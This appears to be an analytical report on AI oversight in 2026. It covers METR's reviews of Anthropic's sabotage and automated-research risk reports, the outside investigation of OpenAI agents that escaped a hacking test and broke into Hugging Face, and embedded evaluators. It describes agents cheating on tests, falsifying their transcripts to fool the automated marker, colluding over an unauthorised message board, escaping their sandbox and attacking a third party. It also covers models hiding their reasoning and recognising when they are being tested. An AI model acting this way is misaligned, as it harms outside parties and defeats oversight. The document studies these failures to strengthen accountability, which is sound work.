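Audits required by law may still change little. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* reports that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much, and warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors.

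### Should a government check be compulsory?

Sexton wants Congress to require an independent judgement on whether each frontier model is safe to release, and to keep any model judged unsafe off the market. He argues that the United States already checks medicines, cars and nuclear technology in advance, and that AI could do harm on a similar scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably the best example for his case. A compulsory check would have stopped Google from opening the model to hundreds of millions of people before the government's testers had seen it, whatever label Google put on the release.

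A legally binding rule could also forbid a company from releasing a model after an alarm. Without such a rule, a company that bears only part of the possible harm may find it cheaper to release the model anyway, as in the invented example from the opening section. While objecting to the Fable order, Anthropic still wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

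But a false alarm now also stops a sound model, and in the same example more than a third of the alarms were false. Much would depend on how serious a finding had to be to stop a model. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the industry could hardly release anything, since every safeguard in use has some weakness. Anthropic was defending its own product, but OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent also failed against seven attacks, and those failures were repairable.

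Another worry is that government review could delay releases, since developers work on a timescale of months and an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. Sexton concedes this and also warns that if the executive branch held the power, a president could use it to punish a company. Private verifiers might be harder for politicians to influence, but their income would come from the companies they check. Sexton favours time limits, reversible decisions and published evaluations, along with at least $100 million a year for CAISI.

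Those conditions seem essential. Without published criteria, a compulsory check would make the secrecy around GPT-5.6 permanent. Opponents can fairly reply that Congress may grant the power without the safeguards, or fund an agency so poorly that it approves everything to clear its backlog. But some government control already exists in 2026. The administration has taken one model off the market and held back another, and a statute could at least require it to give reasons and let a court review them.

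A pre-release check would still miss some problems. CAISI examined ChatGPT agent early but found the two flaws only after release. The jailbreak of Fable 5 that alarmed officials became known only after testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards. In both cases, the company could still repair or withdraw the product. The argument for a compulsory check is stronger for open-weight models such as gpt-oss, which a company can't repair or withdraw once they are released.

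## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Government testers usually don't disclose their reasons. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are easier to inspect because METR lists its objections and marks how serious it thinks each one is. It published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, each weeks or months after Anthropic had put the models to use.

The reviewer of a written safety argument starts from the company's conclusion and examines the evidence for it. For example, a company might argue that a model couldn't secretly sabotage the company's research because staff would notice the plan in the model's written reasoning. A tester would prompt the model to attempt the sabotage, while a reviewer would ask how much of that reasoning anyone monitors, whether the model could act without writing out a plan, and whether the risk would be low even if the answers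 were reassuring.

METR grades each main claim on how clearly Anthropic explains its evidence and how sound the reasoning is, and gives its own view of the claim. It calls an issue "significant" if it casts doubt on a claim without overturning the main conclusion, and "critical" if it would make METR reject that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in its first three reviews, though it came close to finding one in the third.

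### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own, against its developers' wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, it might hide weaknesses in code or corrupt its successors' training data. They described the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

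Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. METR received a draft of the sabotage risk report on 20 August and published its findings on 28 October in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the review, METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

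Anthropic also answered a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. METR planned to compare the answers with what employees believed, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was consistent with the checklist. METR could not directly verify some of the other evidence, such as Anthropic's estimates of how far it had scaled up training between models.

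METR agreed that the risk was very low. It mainly doubted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR thought the model might act on a bad motive almost by instinct, without writing anything about it. It also thought the model might recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, which would make the good results from Anthropic's alignment tests weaker evidence.

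The review also uncovered a factual mistake. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would make its reasoning look more innocent than it is.

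An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of the original issues between the two versions.

### Claude Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026, six days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a report on the model's sabotage risk. METR finished a draft in two weeks, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) came out on 12 March. METR had seen a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report.

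METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and it had two major objections. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios to judge Opus 4.6's alignment without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that made it wonder what else Anthropic had missed. While measuring the models' time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although the two sets of runs weren't strictly comparable.

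METR's second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. METR recommended that Anthropic run more rigorous tests and monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, its programming tool, up from 10%.

Anthropic revised its report after reading the draft review, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues in response. One of the significant issues was over Anthropic's argument that bad goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, to which METR had replied that earlier stages of training could produce them too. METR published reviews of both versions of the report and recommended that people read the first (METR, 2026).

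### Sixteen employees and a 50% chance

METR's third review, published on 8 May 2026, covered the section on automated research and development in a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February. If AI systems could do research by themselves, they might improve AI very quickly or help someone develop a new weapon. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very low.

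The argument was that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic expected AI research to be an early indicator for other fields, so the model probably couldn't automate those either. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had stopped being informative because models scored too well on them, so the claim about entry-level researchers rested mainly on the same survey of 16 employees.

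METR received the survey's questions, some details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers, and some results from internal monitoring of the pace of research. It also drew on the private material from its March review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected to almost every step.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have picked that answer, and Anthropic would have had the same reassuring result. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

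Five of the 16 did not pick that answer at first. Three said a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no sign that anyone had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It worried that people might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in conversation than on a form. Following up only on the alarming answers also leaves mistakes in the other direction uncorrected.

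The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey would help decide whether the model reached ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that calls for stricter protection. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the wording and the small sample as minor issues. It was more concerned that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work, which it had found in its own randomized trials with software developers.

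METR also disputed the later steps of the argument, so even a perfect survey would not have been enough to support it. METR thought AI research probably was an early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic had not explicitly argued for this. The danger might also arise without full automation. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

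METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible claims, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. It would then have asked Anthropic for much more information and rated some issues critical if the answers were unsatisfactory.

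### What Anthropic revised

METR sent Anthropic two versions of the May review on 27 April. The original assessed the report as it stood, and the updated one assumed Anthropic would make its planned corrections. The two versions differed in two ways.

The first concerned the survey's result. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but it told METR privately that one of the five employees it contacted had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR rated this a significant issue but removed it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer.

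The second was a missing word. The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but the report left out "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR expected Anthropic to put the word back.

Both versions included every other objection. The corrections METR expected did not include a new survey or an argument for the missing steps. METR again recommended the original version, which is sensible because the updated one does not list the miscounted answer among METR's objections to the report.

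The review changed the report, but METR described no resulting change to the model, its safeguards or its availability. That isn't surprising, because METR had agreed with the report's conclusion and gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw anything. At that point, the review could at most have changed how Anthropic gathers evidence about later models. Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which neither the February report's argument nor METR's agreement applied.

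### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report covered the period to 15 July and raised the estimated risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe from very low to low. Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, an internal model it has no plans to release.

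METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's risk reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". The review came out on 20 October. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, as it could the earlier reviews, but did neither.

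The other review, published on 5 November, drew on far more evidence. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with access to internal test scores and interviews with staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

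Rodriguez describes that threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. It therefore covers partial automation, the danger METR had raised in May. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. It is unclear whether METR's criticism contributed to the update, since Anthropic had its own reasons to reconsider a threshold that its models were approaching.

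Anthropic wrote in August that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's best guess was that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, according to a quote in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

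Outsiders will struggle to tell whether METR's reviews shape Anthropic's decisions or follow them. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### A review tied to the calendar

Model 2 shows a weakness in any review system triggered by a launch. Under such a system, a model that is never released is never reviewed, however much the company's staff use it. METR has objected to relying on pre-launch tests since at least January 2025, when it published a post on why they are not an adequate framework for managing AI risk (listed in METR's *Updates*).

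METR tried an alternative in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the danger from AI agents working inside all four companies during the same period, 16 February to 16 March, and published the result in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. They also provided unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve, but they received a draft a week before publication and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

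The public report opens with METR's statement that, except where it explicitly notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report does not list every redaction. METR left out some colourful supporting details at the companies' request without mentioning each one, and METR itself decided which omissions were important enough to disclose.

With a fixed review window, a company can't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house, and the reviewer doesn't have to fit its work into the last week before a launch. The reviewer can also look at monitoring, security and staff habits across the company, which a test of one model would mostly miss. Because the review doesn't hold up a release, the company loses less by giving the reviewer time.

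No decision has to wait for the result. METR's report appeared about two months after the window closed, and no company had promised to stop or change anything if METR reached a bad conclusion. Each company could also leave without public notice until it approved the release of its confidential information. All four companies that METR names stayed, but the public would not know if a fifth had joined and left after seeing its private report. This option makes the published results look better than the industry as a whole, since a company with something to hide has the most reason to leave.

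METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that METR's need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its choices, such as how hard to contest redactions. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which would show whether the companies accept stricter terms.

### Did the reviews come too late?

None of METR's five reviews of Anthropic's reports could have stopped a launch. The table counts days from the model's release for the first three reviews and from 15 July, the date the August report applies to, for the last two.

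| Subject of the review | Start of the count | METR published | Days between | Unpublished material METR used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | 22 May 2025 (Opus 4) | 28 October 2025 | 159 | Full report, internal review, checklist answers, one staff interview |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 35 | Full report, internal review, answers to questions |
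| Automated research, February report | 5 February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 8 May 2026 | 92 | Survey questions, monitoring results, material from the March review |
| Misalignment, August report | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 97 | Internal version of the report |
| Automated research, August report | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 | Private version of the report, extensive internal data, staff interviews |

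The delay looks worse given METR's reasoning in the Opus 4.6 reviews. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, it relied on months of public use. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it released the model on 5 February, so it made the decision with a weaker case than the one METR eventually accepted.

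An uneventful launch is fairly good evidence about what a model can do. If Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, some of its many users would probably have noticed and said so. Such a launch is much weaker evidence against sabotage, because a model capable of serious sabotage might hide it. METR's own tests also influenced its May conclusion, and with earlier access it could have run them before the launch.

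A review published after launch can still help reduce the risk, because Anthropic can restrict or withdraw its models, as OpenAI could not with gpt-oss. Several of the ways a model might commit sabotage also arise inside Anthropic, where staff keep using the model for months. METR's advice to monitor nearly all use of Claude Code was still useful in March, although it would have been useful in February too. If Anthropic acted on that advice, it would be better evidence of METR's influence than corrections to the wording of a report.

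Late reviews can also affect later models. The best example is from the pilot, where METR's questions prompted the investigation that corrected Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure. Before METR's review came out, Anthropic had published an account of how it dealt with such pressure in three models, two of them newer than Opus 4, and suggested steps to avoid it in future ones. Anthropic may have been working on the problem anyway.

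A written argument can also cover later models directly. Anthropic's sabotage reports set out the conditions under which their conclusions would still hold for a new model. METR agreed with the conditions in the pilot, but in March it wanted Anthropic to restore the dropped condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. If a later model breaks one of these conditions, Anthropic needs a new argument.

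Anthropic releases models faster than METR publishes reviews. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, before either review of the August report had come out. A finding can still affect the next model if METR tells Anthropic during the review, as it did in the pilot, but the public then learns of the problem after the new model is in use.

METR found in November that Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's threshold for accelerated research by July. This finding is the most serious test of the reply so far. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. If METR is right, those steps may already be overdue.

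Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded the day METR published. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and defended the redactions, saying the redacted details could help others go faster. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its safety policy, along with new steps on safety and security.

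## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the dismissals that followed

METR was also one of two outside organisations that OpenAI let in after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to contact one another, escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

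An investigation always comes after the event, so a better test of whether it was a formality is whether the investigators could contradict the company and whether their findings arrived before its next decisions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were fairly free to contradict OpenAI about how its agents had behaved, but they had no mandate to judge its staff's conduct or whether its repairs would work.

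### Seven questions and six days

OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described them in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. In METR's copy of the report, Wijk and colleagues add that Greenblatt was contracting with METR, so the three worked as one team and produced one report.

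The agreement listed seven questions for the investigators. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. It had, because many of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

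According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had publicly asked for outsiders to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. But the agreed terms left out the causes in training, the fixes, the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

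OpenAI planned one two-day visit and then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. The investigators eventually saw about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and include its raw chain of thought. They also had 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had built, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

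OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave the team free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. As in METR's report on four companies, the team stated at the top of its report that every important redaction was explicitly noted. These redactions include some context on how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited the public version to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

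A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for independence. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that American crash investigators have. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. They also disclosed that, as in that earlier report, the need for good relations with companies had affected some of their choices, though they stood by their conclusions.

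### What the third visit turned up

During the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then roughly 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions from these. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of records, but said they could go ahead without it if they described the gap. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the broader set would have taken much more time.

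On the second visit, the team traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing from the team's transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the team had roughly 30% of it. OpenAI then assembled a larger set using a simple search like the one the team had proposed. By the end of the third visit, on 16 August, the team believed it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

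The extra records changed the findings. The team learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that a transcript showed one command or result when something else had happened. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such changes. The changes the team found were all small trials, and they seemed intended to fool the test's automated marker, not people.

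The best evidence that the investigation was more than a formality is that OpenAI checked the objection, found it was correct and supplied the records. It could have published the early August draft with its warnings and ended the work there.

The team still couldn't read most of the material. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize it, although Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught Sol making errors and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that Sol was lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

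### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI had received the investigators' drafts, and wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that their work "informed its own analysis". The investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and the terms of their investigation did not include confirming it.

Both accounts attribute most of the attack to an unreleased research model and a small part to Sol. Wijk and colleagues added that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives no count of the agents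 and does not mention the falsified transcripts.

The accounts also give different impressions of how much ethical concerns restrained the agents. OpenAI quoted several agents that refused to take part or objected to a tactic, and concluded that some ethical boundaries could remain active. One of these agents vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Wijk and colleagues also describe this agent, but think it probably joined the attack as well. Of 533 agents they counted on the board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in. They found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

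OpenAI and the outside investigators also disagree slightly about motive. OpenAI called the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the marking worked, since many already had the answer and feared being disqualified for how they had obtained it. OpenAI also describes that fear, so the two accounts differ in emphasis.

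OpenAI disclosed the most damaging facts about itself. One of its teams had noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system. It repaired the system and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. Axios made this failure the headline of its report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

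OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that sequence, but the outside team had no authority to examine it. The team also didn't check OpenAI's more reassuring claims, such as its estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complained that OpenAI's report contained essentially no verbatim reasoning from its models or its employees. OpenAI's public summary does quote the models, but not the staff who decided to let the test continue, whose reasoning would be more useful for judging the company.

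### Reports and pauses by date

OpenAI had contained the incident before the investigators arrived. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July and had halted all training and use of the main model by 25 July. It is harder to tell whether the investigation influenced the later decisions, because OpenAI received drafts throughout August.

| Date in 2026 | Outside investigation | OpenAI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
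| 20–25 July | | Stops the test, then the main model |
| 29 July | Terms agreed, first visit begins | |
| 1–2 August | First draft and a revision | |
| 7 August | Second report, based on about 285 transcripts | |
| 18 August | | Announces a two-week training pause |
| 19 August | Third report, based on about 1,300 transcripts | |
| 26 August | Publication | Publishes its own report |
| 28 August | | Restarts its largest planned training run |
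| By 25 September | | Announces a new, broader pause |
| 28 September | | Reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned runs stayed on hold afterwards. If the two weeks were already over on 18 August, the pause began by about 4 August, when OpenAI had only the first draft, with its warning that the evidence was incomplete. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that better safeguards had become more urgent because of the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. On 6 September OpenAI again linked the pause to the incident. It did not credit the outside investigation in either explanation.

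OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, two days after the reports came out, according to its *Path to Astra*. By then it had held the investigators' full findings for nine days, so it had time to consider them. But the investigation's terms had excluded whether the new safeguards would work, which whoever approved the restart needed to know. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. The investigators' report could not show whether OpenAI had met such standards before the restart.

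The September decisions had more recent causes. OpenAI paused a broad range of work with its most capable models after an agent in training got past internet restrictions on 20 September, according to Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

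That is the same kind of fault as in July, and OpenAI had been testing for it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a new test, informed by the incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability. The unrequested attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute saw in its own simulations with Astra support that caution.

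The incident therefore changed how OpenAI tests its models, and that testing may have contributed to the decision on GPT-6.1. The outside investigation may have helped OpenAI understand what to test for. But OpenAI's own researchers were already working on the transcripts. OpenAI has not publicly attributed any of these pauses, or the shelving, to what METR and Redwood found.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

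About five weeks after the reports, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report.

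Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says the company didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

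Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. The letter says his work involved other companies and that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that colleagues would now expect the same treatment if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

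OpenAI denies that the dismissals were a punishment for speaking out. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its first statement to the Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said an internal investigation had confirmed the misconduct. It also told the Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. When OpenAI defended the dismissals on 9 October, it still did not say what the information was or who had received it.

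The public can't verify either account because nobody has published the policy, the findings of the internal investigation or a record of the exit calls. The accounts are also partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still give it something he isn't allowed to share, which would fit OpenAI's description. A company can also enforce a real rule against people it wants to dismiss for other reasons. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider would need to know what each of the three shared and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct from others.

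The timing of the dismissals proves little. They came soon after an investigation that had embarrassed OpenAI, but also just after its staff had spent weeks handling sensitive records with outsiders, when a breach of the rules was most likely. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying no more, as thezvi concedes, but he thinks the company's record justifies scepticism. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that in 2024 the company dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

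### What staff will tell the next reviewer

Outside investigators need to talk to employees as well as read documents, because employees know which documents exist. During the August investigation, one OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed requests from strangers. Several others said that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Both points were outside the seven questions, and almost all the transcripts the team saw were from July. OpenAI later gave a similar explanation of the collaboration in its report.

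After the dismissals, a researcher might hesitate to volunteer information to the investigators. If Korbak's account is right, he lost his job over conversations that were part of the investigation and still doesn't know which of them weren't allowed. A colleague who hears this and can't tell what is allowed has good reason to answer only the exact question, or to ask a lawyer first. The investigators would still get their transcripts, but they would be less likely to hear that a dataset is incomplete or that the same thing happened two months earlier, and they might not realise that anyone had held back.

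However, confidentiality rules also make these investigations possible. OpenAI let METR read raw reasoning that competitors would like to see, on the understanding that OpenAI controlled what information left the company. If employees were passing on secrets outside the agreed procedure and OpenAI ignored it, other companies would become more reluctant to admit reviewers. Dismissing someone need not frighten people who follow the rules if the company specifies the breach, but otherwise they have to guess what the person was dismissed for.

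There is little direct evidence so far that staff have become more guarded. The three researchers say their former colleagues are afraid, but they are parties to the dispute. Thezvi noted that people still at OpenAI had not commented publicly, which could reflect fear, agreement with the company or ordinary caution. Obstacles to speaking candidly also predate this case. Transformer noted in 2024 that employees reportedly had no confidential way to give information to the investigators who examined Sam Altman's conduct after the board's failed attempt to remove him in 2023.

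In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They were particularly concerned about OpenAI's relationship with METR, since Korbak and Balesni feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from it. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations.

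Written rules would be a better sign than that agreement, especially if they protected employees who answer an approved reviewer in good faith. Reviewers could ask for this protection in their terms, along with interviews without managers or company lawyers. They could also publish how many employees declined to speak to them, which would give outsiders a first indication of whether people at OpenAI have become more cautious.

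## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access close to that of the company's own staff. Most evaluators so far have worked from outside, either testing a nearly finished model for a few days or reading a report after the launch. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. An embedded team should have less trouble with all three. It can follow a model through training, testing and internal use without waiting for an invitation before each launch.

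Evaluators placed inside the companies might have learned more in two earlier cases. At Anthropic, a team with access to the training records might have found the dataset left out of Claude Opus 4's training, and could have repeated Apollo's tests on the final version before launch. At OpenAI, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have searched for transcripts themselves instead of relying on staff to choose them.

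Embedded evaluators can also study a model's behaviour in ordinary internal work, where there are fewer signs of a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Records of real use don't remove that problem, but evaluators can compare them with the test results.

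### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay dated 12 September 2026. That month he said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged on the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

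Within days, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Another part of Accenture's business promotes Anthropic's tools to companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessments on 22 September. They cover four areas and include time for the company to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the areas:

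- the safety arguments for training a model, using it internally and releasing it
- critical safeguards
- dangerous capabilities, including hacking and self-improvement
- serious incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions

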